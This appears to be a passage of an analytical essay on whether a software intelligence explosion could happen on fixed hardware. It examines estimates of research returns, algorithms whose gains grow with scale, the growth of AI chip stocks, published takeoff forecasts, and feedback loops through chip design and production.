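Ho and Whitfill also measured research effort by counting published papers. Tadepalli lists the resulting values of r as 1.89 for language models (range 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (range 0.73 to 2.09). Multiplying by a labour weight of one-third reduces the central estimates to about 0.6 and 0.4, and the top of the language-model range to just above 1. A count of papers on language misses some of the research behind language models, because fields borrow from each other. For example, language models use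 "residual connections", an idea that owes a great deal to computer vision.

All of these corrections assume that σ is 1. If it is lower, r on fixed hardware falls further as AI labour becomes abundant.

### Algorithms that improve with scale

A scale-dependent algorithm can produce measured progress for years after its discovery. Suppose a new design needs half as much computation as the old one in small training runs, but only a hundredth as much in large ones. If a company adopts the new design and keeps enlarging its training runs, the design's advantage will grow from twofold to a hundredfold. A study that compares each year's models with the old design will count that increase as software progress, even though nobody has invented anything since the new design.

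Much of the progress in language models may have happened this way. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance fell about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions responsible in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

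The researchers began with a small *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, and swapped its modern components for older ones. Most individual components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the modern components and the switch to transformers from *LSTMs*, an earlier type of network for processing text, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Including other researchers' estimates for better data and a few untested changes brought the total to about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

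Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters. A tenfold increase in computation reduced the transformer's avoidable prediction error by 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as a transformer to reach a lenient error target, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2017, when the transformer appeared, gives a factor of about 77.

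The other scale-dependent change was the switch to the Chinchilla rule of enlarging models and training data equally. An earlier rule, named after Jared Kaplan, put most additional computation into larger models. The two give similar results in small training runs but diverge in large ones. At the scale of 2023, the estimated gains are:

| Change | Efficiency gain | Doublings | Share of doublings |
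|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352× | 8.5 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 1.9 | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6× | 1.4 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, a tiny amount by current standards, the total gain might have been just 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings.

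The exact figures are very uncertain. The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the study extrapolates to about 100,000 times as much computation as its largest LSTM runs used. Changing the gap between the two designs' rates of improvement by 25% moves the total from 3,360 to either 485 or 35,860, depending on the direction of the change. The LSTMs might also have done better with more careful tuning, since few people have studied how best to scale them up. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the progress in all these variations. By contrast, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, but noted that this could be too low if the transformer also made additional computation easier to use.

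The scale-dependent share could also be higher than 88%. James Tillman argues in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) that Gundlach and colleagues underestimate the gain from *mixture-of-experts* models, which use only part of the network for each token. Their study assumes a twofold gain at every scale, but Tillman cites two other studies that found 7-fold and 20-fold gains, which grew with the amount of computation.

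Researchers can sometimes discover an algorithm with less hardware than they need to benefit fully from it. A transformer was already several times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny experiments, so researchers could probably have noticed its advantage without larger training runs, though they would have gained much less from it. The Chinchilla rule is a better example of a discovery that needed hardware. Kaplan's rule was wrong partly because it was based on small experiments, and the error mattered little until training runs became large.

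Measured software progress also depends on the choice of baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models trained with more computation each year. The models become about 63% more efficient every year compared with LSTMs, but they are always twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, which implies no progress. An analyst who used LSTMs as the baseline could therefore estimate a substantial r for a field in which research had stopped.

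### Two opposite corrections to r

Anson Ho worked on both the 22,000-fold estimate and the analysis of OpenAI. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho finds that earlier estimates of r contain two large errors in opposite directions.

Eth and Davidson probably underestimate how fast software improves. Their sources put the improvement in training efficiency at about threefold a year, whereas Ho's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, Ho's best guess would roughly double r, rather than increase it several-fold as Ho writes. This is because r depends on the number of doublings in efficiency, which would rise only from 1.6 to 3.3 a year.

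The same estimates also don't account for algorithms whose benefits depend on scale, so they credit research with gains that came from larger training runs. Ho doesn't know which error is bigger, but came away thinking that an intelligence explosion was less likely than before.

Better data complicates both corrections. Ho points out that DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2 and has a fairly similar design, yet tenfold annual progress would make it about a million times as efficient. Carefully filtered and artificially generated training data might explain much of that gain. Researchers could perhaps keep improving data without larger training runs, and fixed hardware would then matter less.

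Some gains from data still depend on hardware. DistilBERT, a language model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's abilities and needed only 3% of the computation, but that figure excludes the computation used to train BERT itself. Ho notes that this kind of copying, called *distillation*, reduces the computation needed for existing abilities but doesn't give a company access to more advanced ones.

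Scale-dependence might make an explosion more likely. In Tillman's view, each increase in scale makes a new group of algorithms worth looking for. If the largest training runs used 10^32 operations by the time the hardware stock stopped growing, AI researchers might find many methods that nobody could have tested at 10^27. An explosion on fixed hardware could then depend on how much the stock had grown beforehand. Tillman suspects that reinforcement learning depends on scale in this way. It rewards a model's successful attempts at a problem, so a model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from. No study has measured how the benefit changes with scale.

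### How Davidson and Houlden arrive at 1.2

Davidson and Houlden try to remove the effect of growing hardware in two of the five adjustments behind their median r:

| Adjustment | r | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.4 | Epoch AI's estimate for the training efficiency of computer vision |
| More capable models | 2.8 | Doubling training efficiency is worth about two doublings in the number of AI researchers |
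| Improvements after training | 4 | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools add to the gains from training |
| No growth in experiments | 3 | Companies can no longer run more experiments each year simply by adding chips |
| No growth in scale | 1.7 | Researchers can no longer pick the easy ideas at each new scale |
| Ideas get harder to find | 1.2 | Software will be closer to its limits by 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The factor of two for more capable models is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity.

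For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls evenly to zero over about ten tenfold improvements in software, as in their simulation. That means r falls by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement, or by about 0.5 over the three expected by 2030. If companies automated AI research sooner, after only one tenfold improvement, r would be about 1.5 because they would have used up fewer of the easy ideas.

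Davidson and Houlden chose the cut from 4 to 3, for experiments, by judgement rather than calculation. They keep it small because they think the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs grew along with the hardware, so new chips did not increase the number of such experiments.

The paper's own growth equation would justify a larger cut if smaller experiments also matter. With equal weights and OpenAI's growth rates, r should fall by 60%, from 4 to about 1.6. A cut of only 25% implies that the number of useful experiments grew a third as fast as research staff, or by about 33% a year, while spending on compute grew 3.7-fold. That is possible, but then adding chips after full automation would not help much with experiments either.

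### What the ratio of 9 to 16 measures

The cut in r from 3 to 1.7 depends on two estimates of how quickly training efficiency doubled in image recognition. Epoch AI found that it took nine months, and OpenAI found that it took 16 months. OpenAI measured how much computation was needed to match a single system from 2012. Davidson and Houlden treat OpenAI's estimate as the rate of progress without growing scale, so they multiply r by 9/16.

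The two studies differ in other ways. As Eth and Davidson report, Epoch AI's estimate covers 2012 to 2022, while OpenAI's stops in 2019. If progress sped up after that, Epoch AI's doubling time would be shorter even if scale made no difference. OpenAI's results also vary widely by task. Its rougher analyses found doubling times of four to six months for translation and four months for Go, both shorter than Epoch AI's nine months for images.

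OpenAI also measured progress at a fixed level of ability rather than on fixed hardware. As algorithms improved, the computation needed to match the 2012 system fell 44-fold, so OpenAI was measuring progress at ever smaller scales, where scale-dependent algorithms help least. A company with a fixed stock of chips could keep its training runs the same size and benefit more from those algorithms, which suggests that 9/16 is too harsh a correction. But researchers discovered the algorithms in OpenAI's data while their hardware was growing, and might have taken longer without that growth, which suggests that 9/16 is too mild.

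Tillman makes a cleaner comparison using an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' results. It follows the same algorithms over the same years, once with growing training runs and once with runs of constant size. With growing training runs, efficiency rises 21,400-fold and doubles about every 7 months. With runs held at 10^18 operations, it rises 155-fold and doubles about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubles a little over half as often with constant runs, a ratio close to 9/16. In the revised results, it doubles only 37% as often at a constant 10^16 operations as it does with growing training runs.

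These comparisons suggest that a cut of roughly half is reasonable, but they extrapolate from very small models. They also assume that each algorithm gets discovered. The 155-fold gain at constant scale comes almost entirely from the transformer, a one-time invention.

Applying the corrections to OpenAI's growth rates shows how much the result depends on uncertain inputs. The table first attributes all progress to researchers, then counts hardware for experiments as an input. It then adds Davidson and Houlden's allowances for capability and for improvements after training, and finally multiplies by 9/16. The tenfold rows omit the allowance for improvements after training because Ho's figure already includes them.

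| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Labour weight | Researchers get all the credit | Experiments counted | With other software gains | With fixed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1/2 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1/3 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 10-fold | 1/2 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 10-fold | 1/3 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Only one of the four cases ends with r above 1, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find by 2030. The corrections may overlap, since some of the progress that needed more experiments also needed larger ones. Even so, Davidson and Houlden's median of 1.2 seems somewhat high unless software improves much faster than threefold a year, or the number of useful experiments has grown far more slowly than the hardware stock. Eth and Davidson's earlier range for fixed hardware, from about 0.5 to 2, seems a fairer summary of the evidence.

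### What would happen if compute growth slowed

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) attribute 46% of the growth in the length of tasks AI can complete to software and the other 54% to compute. Tadepalli uses their 46% estimate.

This split alone does not predict the effect of a slowdown, because slower compute growth might also slow the search for algorithms. At one extreme, software would keep improving at the same rate. At the other, it would slow down in proportion to compute, as it eventually does in the growth equation when experiments are the only bottleneck. With task length doubling every 131 days at present, the two assumptions give:

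| Growth of compute | Doubling time if software is unaffected | Doubling time if software slows in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| Continues as now | 131 days | 131 days |
| Half as fast | 179 days | 262 days |
| Stops | 285 days | Progress stops |

A 20-fold increase in length, roughly from a working day to a working month, takes about a year and a half at the present pace. If compute grew half as fast, the same increase would take 2.1 years if software progress were unaffected and 3.1 years if it also slowed by half. Slower software progress therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the delay in the second case.

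Neither assumption allows for AI speeding up research, which could make up for some of the lost compute. Assuming that software progress slows in proportion to compute also rules out a software explosion from the start, so forecasts that assume this cannot be evidence against one.

### Companies that are short of chips

Companies with too few chips come closest to a natural experiment, but their release dates are hard to interpret. If a company lost access to many of its chips and the gap between its major releases doubled, this would show that how often it can release a model depends heavily on chips.

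The time between releases would be a weaker measure of software progress, because it includes the final training run. A company that lost half its chips would need about twice as long for the same run, even if its researchers were finding new algorithms as quickly as before. The company could also release smaller models on its old schedule, which would hide a slowdown in research.

Suppose, though, that the whole delay came from slower software progress. While humans do most of the research, fewer chips mean fewer experiments but not fewer researchers. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, the pace of progress is then proportional to C^0.3, and the company would have to lose about 90% of its chips for the pace to halve. If AI did all the research, the pace would be proportional to C^0.6, and losing about 70% of the chips would halve it. Comparing these figures with the share of its chips that a company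 actually lost would roughly test the growth equation.

The Chinese company DeepSeek's apparent success with fewer chips may lead people to underestimate how much fixed hardware would hold back a software explosion. Within months of OpenAI's release of o1, an early reasoning model, DeepSeek seemed to have caught up while using less computation for training. Fast software progress would help explain this, but Ho suspects that distillation also played a part. A company that is behind can also read published research and learn from competitors' successes which ideas are worth trying, whereas the leading company in a software explosion would have nobody to copy.

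Looking at where new algorithms come from would be more informative than comparing release dates. Ho and Whitfill suggest checking whether software advances come mostly from companies with a lot of compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. If researchers kept making discoveries at the same rate after moving to a company with far fewer chips, that would be good evidence that past progress depended more on people than on hardware.

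## How much hardware would arrive in time, and what forecasts say it adds

New chips can speed up an intelligence explosion only if they arrive before it ends. At recent rates, the world's stock of AI chips grows enough in a year to make a large difference. Over a few months, a company would depend mainly on chips it had already ordered or could take over from other users.

### How fast the stock is growing

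The world's stock of AI chips roughly tripled in 2025, to the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). This counts every chip sold, but data centres take time to install them, so probably only about 12 to 16 million were running at the end of the year.

Growth is a little slower now. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. For a while, the total stock can grow at a faster rate than the additions, because there are few older chips. If the stock tripled in 2025, about 13 million of the 20 million chips were new that year. Adding 2.5 times as many in 2026 would bring the total to about 53 million, or 2.7 times the previous year's. After that, the stock's growth would slow towards 2.5-fold a year.

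The annual tripling in the earlier worked examples is therefore slightly too fast for the world as a whole but too slow for the leading developers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which is about a fourfold increase each year.

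Companies have already committed the money for further growth. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, although some of this pays for leases, power contracts and maintenance. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. OpenAI alone committed about $50 billion to computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. It expects its data centres to draw a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts in 2027, up from 1.9 at the end of 2025. If that means 12 gigawatts, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year, and its computing power will grow faster because newer chips do more calculations per watt.

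Such growth is much less certain to continue into the 2030s. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June 2026 that capital spending at five of the largest companies was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. If spending stopped rising after 2026, the stock would still grow, because each dollar buys about 30% more computing power every year. It would grow about 1.8-fold in 2027, 1.6-fold in 2028, and eventually only 1.3-fold a year.

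Such a slowdown would matter most in a fizzle. In the example where r is 0.6, software eventually doubles 4.75 times a year if hardware triples every year, but only about 1.1 times a year if hardware grows 1.3-fold every year.

### One developer's share

A single developer can expand faster than the industry by taking a larger share of the world's chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the AI computing power in operation. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. The rest ran smaller companies' models, recommendation systems and many other applications.

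An AI company can gain computing power quickly by renting chips that already exist. Anthropic, for example, agreed to rent Colossus 1, a data centre built by its competitor xAI. The site has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which added about a quarter to the roughly 1.2 million that Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Anthropic's prospectus implies that it spent about $3.3 billion on computing in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion in the third. The two figures may not cover exactly the same costs, and the price of renting chips rose by about 30% during the year, but Anthropic's computing power probably still more than doubled in six months.

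Companies with other businesses could also reassign chips internally. Google had about 4 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025, and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used an estimated 1.6 million of them. Giving DeepMind the rest would multiply its stock by 2.5, but Google would have to cut off its cloud customers. OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and customers in 2025, so it could at most double its research hardware by reassigning chips. With λ at 0.6, that doubling would make software improve about 52% faster.

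A company can grow its chip stock only so much by taking over other users' chips. If OpenAI had obtained every AI chip running at the end of 2025, its stock would have grown about ninefold and its software would have improved 3.8 times as fast. Epoch AI also gives an example in which two leading companies together start with 20% of the world's computing power and quadruple their stock each year while the world's triples. They would have about 80% of the total within five years. After that, their stock could not grow much faster than chip production.

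Competition could make chips hard to obtain well before then. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand for tokens is growing about tenfold. A developer that had automated AI research might be willing to outbid everyone else, but some chips would already be committed to other buyers under long contracts.

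### Orders and deliveries

An explosion that lasts months leaves little time to order more hardware. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months to install chips after delivery, and by late 2025 it had reduced this to weeks. But installation comes last, after someone has made the chips and provided a building with enough electricity. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to an expansion with Amazon that should bring one gigawatt of chips online by the end of the year, while the rest of the capacity in that month's deals will arrive over several years. So even a company with established suppliers may wait most of a year for the first large part of an order.

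The table shows how much a steadily growing stock would add over different periods, again with λ at 0.6:

| Growth of the stock | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold a year | 1.3× the chips, 15% faster | 1.6× the chips, 32% faster | 2.5× the chips, 73% faster |
| 3-fold a year | 1.3× the chips, 18% faster | 1.7× the chips, 39% faster | 3× the chips, 93% faster |
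| 4-fold a year | 1.4× the chips, 23% faster | 2× the chips, 52% faster | 4× the chips, 130% faster |

In the earlier example with r at 1.2, software reaches its singularity after 10.8 months on fixed hardware, or after 8.5 months if the stock of chips triples every year and new chips arrive from the first day. If the company had nothing on order when it automated AI research, and new chips started arriving six months later, the singularity would come after 10.3 months. If the chips took a year to start arriving, they would come too late to make any difference.

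In an explosion this fast, the new hardware that matters is therefore hardware the company ordered a year or two earlier, when it may not have known that automation was close. Fast-growing developers have an advantage because they always have a lot of hardware on order. In a slower explosion, orders placed after automation also matter.

### The forecast with fixed hardware

The most detailed published forecast of a software intelligence explosion, a Forethought paper by Davidson and Houlden, leaves out all this new hardware. They ran their model many times, each time drawing the initial speed-up, the distance to the limits of software, and r at random from the ranges given earlier. Reaching those limits takes the equivalent of 6 to 16 years of recent AI progress. They also varied λα, which measures how strongly the pace responds to more AI researchers, between 0.15 and 0.6.

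In 57% of these simulations, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18% at least ten years did. For four months, the figures were 41% and 12%. Davidson and Houlden conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as it has been, and possibly ten times, but not 30 times without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

Two inputs largely determine how much hardware can matter. One is how fast software progresses at the start, since a faster explosion leaves less time for chips to arrive. Surveys of AI researchers implied that full automation would make software progress 10 to 28 times as fast, and a simple version of the growth equation gave a factor of 15. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because less capable AI would already have made some of the easy improvements.

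The other is the distance to the limits of software, which determines how large the explosion can become. Davidson and Houlden guess that the first AI able to automate AI research will need about 10^28 operations to train, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 during a lifetime of learning. This suggests that training could become about 10,000 times as efficient before it matched human learning. They then add another 4 to 10 orders of magnitude because human learning is far from ideal. For instance, people see relatively little data, and much of it is irrelevant to AI research. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that these numbers involve a lot of guesswork.

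### What hardware growth would add

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked Davidson why the model left out hardware growth. The reader expected a developer's compute to grow two- to fourfold a year during the explosion, and pointed out that, according to the paper, compute accounts for half of recent progress.

Davidson's conservative estimate was that hardware would keep adding half a year of progress each year, as it does now. An explosion that would otherwise fit four years of progress into one would then fit four and a half. But this estimate assumes that software improves at the same rate no matter how many chips there are.

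His less conservative answer included the effect of hardware on software. With r at 0.5, he said, each doubling of compute eventually leads to one doubling of software, so hardware growth would add a full year of progress per year instead of half a year. He guessed that the addition might be about the same if r started above 1, because r would fall as the explosion went on.

This rule of one software doubling per hardware doubling matches the growth equation if new chips are only used for more experiments. If they also run more AI researchers, each hardware doubling eventually brings two software doublings. But Davidson's answer seems to count a doubling of software as much progress as a doubling of hardware. In the paper, half a year's worth of progress takes four doublings of software but only a tripling of hardware, or about 1.6 doublings. With both corrections, hardware growth adds about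 0.4 years of progress through software and 0.5 directly, for a total of 0.9, which is still close to Davidson's answer of about a year.

The reader was not convinced. They expected progress after full automation to be almost proportional to compute, so that ten times as much compute would make progress about eight times as fast. Adding a fixed half year or year to an explosion already producing many years of progress seemed to them far too little.

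Davidson agreed that more compute would speed up progress. He estimated that tripling the compute used for training would roughly double the pace, and that also tripling the compute used to run AI researchers might triple it. This threefold increase is larger than the one in the growth equation with λ at 0.6, where tripling the stock makes progress 1.9 times as fast. But he thought a faster explosion might not go much further. More compute might fit ten years of progress into six months instead of twelve. Progress would then slow fairly quickly once r fell below 1, so the whole year might still contain only about 11 years of progress.

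The model's median values show how both can be true. They put the limits of software 11 years of progress away, or 88 doublings. (The earlier illustrations used 36 doublings, which measures the distance in training efficiency. Each doubling of training efficiency is worth two or more doublings in the number of AI researchers.) The results are approximately:

| Hardware | Time to first 35 doublings of software | Doublings in the first year | Years of progress from software |
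|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 12 months | 35 | 4.4 |
| Triples during the year, with λ at 0.6 | 9.2 months | 41 | 5.1 |
| Triples during the year, with pace proportional to hardware | 8.1 months | 45 | 5.6 |
| Ten times as large from the start, making progress eight times as fast | 1.5 months | 56 | 7 |

In the last row, the first 35 doublings take an eighth of the time. Software then doubles only 21 more times in the remaining ten and a half months, because r has fallen to about 0.7 and keeps falling. So although progress is eight times as fast at any given level of software, the company makes only about 60% more software progress in a year.

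Hardware that triples during the year adds 0.8 years of progress through software if λ is 0.6, or 1.2 years if the pace is proportional to hardware. It also contributes half a year directly, for a total of 1.3 to 1.7 years. This is somewhat more than Davidson guessed, but much less than the increase in speed might suggest. The lead in software also levels off. With λ at 0.6, it is a little over six doublings after one year and still under seven after two, even though there are nine times as many chips by then.

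These calculations use only the median values and assume that new chips do not raise the limits on software. An explosion that began more slowly would gain more from new hardware, and one with more distant limits could keep its higher speed for longer.

### The gradual-boost variant

Davidson also told the reader that the paper already included a version with hardware growth, called "gradual boost". Here, AI speeds up software research by 10% at first, and the speed-up grows each year until it reaches its full size of 2 to 32 times after five years. This growth represents rising compute, which doubles 12 times over the five years and then stops growing. At least three years of progress happen within one year in 59% of simulations, and at least ten years of progress do in 32%.

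It would be easy to conclude that hardware growth nearly doubles the chance of a very large explosion, from 18% to 32%. But Davidson and Houlden changed two other inputs at the same time, because this version starts years earlier, when software is less advanced:

| Input | Main model | Gradual boost |
|---|---|---|
| Range of r at the start | 0.4 to 3.6 | 0.57 to 5.1 |
| Chance that r starts above 1 | 58% | 74% |
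| Distance to the limits of software | 6 to 16 years of progress | 9 to 19 years |
| Chance that the limits are at least 10 years of progress away | 60% | 90% |

A simulation can't fit ten years of software progress into one year if the limits are only eight years of progress away. Moving the limits further away therefore makes ten years of progress in one year possible in many more simulations. It has much less effect on the chance of three years of progress, which the original limits always allowed. This fits the results, in which the chance of at least three years hardly changed. Davidson and Houlden think the new values for r and the limits are the likely reason for the more dramatic results.

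The variant is also of little use for studying hardware that arrives after full automation, because compute stops growing just when AI reaches its full effect on research. Davidson suggested choosing a larger final boost, so that the last part of the five years represented growth after automation. That could work, but the user would have to decide how much the extra chips sped up research, which is the question being studied.

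The assumed growth is fast even before automation. Twelve doublings in five years is growth of about 5.3-fold a year, compared with fourfold at OpenAI. At threefold a year, they would take more than seven and a half years. A fairer test would be to run the model twice with the same r and the same limits, once with hardware growth and once without.

### Forecasts in which hardware keeps growing

Davidson had included hardware growth in an earlier model, published in 2023 as *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. That model covers spending on chips, research into better chips and research into software, and AI gradually takes over tasks in all three, so the hardware stock never stops growing. According to a summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, its main prediction is that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic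 value, to all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

Software and hardware improve together throughout this prediction, so it does not show how much hardware contributes after full automation. Davidson also did not design the model to describe that period well. The 2025 paper drops hardware to study software in more detail.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superintelligence, also assumed that the compute used for training did not increase. Its median forecast was about one year from an AI that could do all of a company's coding to superintelligence.

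In December 2025, their organisation, AI Futures Project, replaced this with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), in which a developer's compute keeps growing after full automation. The model focuses on *research taste*, the ability to choose good research directions and learn as much as possible from each experiment. Coding also matters, but less over time, because a company with unlimited coding labour is still short of compute for experiments.

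To separate self-improvement from hardware growth, the AI Futures Project asks what would happen if only research taste improved after full automation. In the median case, each doubling of the research speed-up from AI would take 20% longer than the last, so the fifth would take about twice as long as the first. Successive doublings get faster in only 38% of simulations. In most of the others, progress from taste alone fizzles out, and fast progress depends on gains from compute and coding. In the slowest simulations, AI reaches superintelligence only if compute increases further.

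With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and 43% within three years. The median time is longer than in *AI 2027* despite the growing hardware, mainly because the new model assumes that research taste improves more slowly, so comparing the two forecasts doesn't isolate the effect of hardware. But the new forecast has fewer very slow outcomes as well as fewer very fast ones, and the AI Futures Project attributes this to the growing supply of compute. This is consistent with the growth equation, in which new chips make little difference to an explosion that is over in months but keep a slower one going.

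Lifland's personal adjustments are also larger over longer periods. He raises the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year from 26% to 30%, and within three years from 43% to 60%. One of his main reasons is that the model leaves out how AI could speed up chip design and production.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who also works on the model, points out that if automation comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make the explosion extremely fast. If the stock grows 2.5- to 3-fold a year, a two-year delay would mean starting with six to nine times as many chips. With λ at 0.6, software at a given level would then improve 3 to 3.7 times as fast. In the model, however, simulations in which automation comes early also tend to have fast explosions, because the same inputs speed up research both before and after automation.

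### The 2026 updates

The AI Futures Project moved its forecasts of automation much earlier during 2026, which leaves less time for new hardware to arrive beforehand. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) kept nearly the same dates in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* but began to base them on how much AI speeds up software engineers.

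The largest change in the forecasts came in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) now forecasts that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If both happened within 2027, almost all the chips involved would be ones that companies had already bought or ordered.

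The update relies heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone speeds up progress 1.7 times. When they keep only the simulations that match this figure, the median date for an AI that can replace the best researchers is February 2027.

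Estimating this date requires separating the effect of AI from that of hardware, which is difficult at a company whose compute spending is growing fourfold a year. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration. If AI were responsible for only half of the acceleration, it would be multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.4 instead of 1.7. The same observations would then imply a later date for full automation, when there would be more chips for AI researchers to use.

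## When better software also produces more and better chips

In the examples so far, hardware either stays fixed or grows at a rate that AI progress does not affect. But AI that can do the work of AI researchers could probably do much of a chip designer's work too, and robots might eventually build chip factories. Better software would then lead to more computing power, which would help researchers improve software further. Unlike steady hardware growth, growth that speeds up as AI improves can create a singularity that would not occur on fixed hardware.

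### The chip-technology and chip-production loops

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes two feedback loops that run through hardware. In the *chip-technology loop*, AI designs better chips by taking over the research of companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits onto silicon. In the *chip-production loop*, AI and robots make more chips by doing all the work, from mining the raw materials to building and running the factories.

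AI would probably automate software research first, because all of it happens on computers and AI companies can collect training data from their own work. Chip research involves more varied tasks and some physical experiments, and experienced researchers pass on much of their knowledge in person. Chip production would come last because it requires advanced robots.

The table gives the paper's rough estimates for each loop. "Accelerate" means that each step in AI capabilities takes less time than the one before. The percentages don't account for regulation, conflict or other human obstacles.

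| Loop | Main delays | Chance that this loop alone makes progress accelerate | Chance together with the loops above it | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training new models (about 3 months) | 50% | 50% | 12 factors of ten |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories (months) and making the new chips (many months) | 65% | 75% | 6 factors of ten |
| Chip production | Building new factories (years) | 80% | 90% | 5 factors of ten, using energy captured on Earth |

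The loops most likely to accelerate are also the slowest to take effect. A factory can often start making a new chip design within weeks, but a few new chips make little difference to the total stock. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate from the growth of Nvidia's revenue that factories need about a year to make as many AI chips as already exist. If AI designed a chip that ran twice as fast as current ones and factories switched to it at once, the stock's total computing power would triple over that year instead of doubling. With λ at 0.6, software would then improve about 28% faster than with the old design. Better machines from ASML would take longer to have an effect, since ASML would first have to build them and factories would have to install them.

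### Adding the returns

The combined chances are higher because the loops reinforce each other. Under a simple rule from the companion note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), progress accelerates if the values of r for all the loops involved add up to more than 1.

Suppose r is 0.6 for software and 0.5 for chip technology, so neither loop could sustain acceleration alone. When cumulative research in both fields doubles, software improves by 0.6 doublings and chip technology by 0.5. AI labour depends on software multiplied by hardware, so it grows by 1.1 doublings. The next doubling of cumulative research requires twice as much work, but AI labour has slightly more than doubled, so it takes less time.

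The note's estimate of r for chip technology is about 4, much higher than 0.5. The estimate starts at 5, based on past progress in computing power per dollar. It falls to 3 if researchers' thinking makes up 60% of the inputs to hardware research, with equipment and other things making up the rest. It then doubles to 6 because better chips both run more AI researchers and train more capable ones, and falls to about 4 because ideas get harder to find.

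If r were 4, chip technology would explode even if software stopped improving. The three authors give acceleration only a 65% chance because they have little confidence in that estimate. One reason for their doubt is that some experts think current chip technology is close to its limits. They also expect the loops to succeed or fail together, partly because more intelligence may not help much with research, which would weaken all of them. If software and chip technology had independent chances of 50% and 65%, at least one would be strong enough 82.5% of the time, and the total chance would be higher still because the loops might be strong enough only when combined. The three authors' estimate is lower, at 75%.

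### Two technologies that help each other

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, put these feedback loops into a general model of economic growth. In the simplest version, there are just two technologies, software (S) and hardware (H):

growth rate of S ∝ S^(−βS) × H^(φS)

growth rate of H ∝ H^(−βH) × S^(φH)

The two β parameters describe how quickly each technology becomes harder to improve. If software also speeds up its own research, βS is net of that effect. φS is how strongly better hardware speeds up software research, and φH is how strongly better software speeds up hardware research. For simplicity, the chip stock is assumed to rise in proportion to H.

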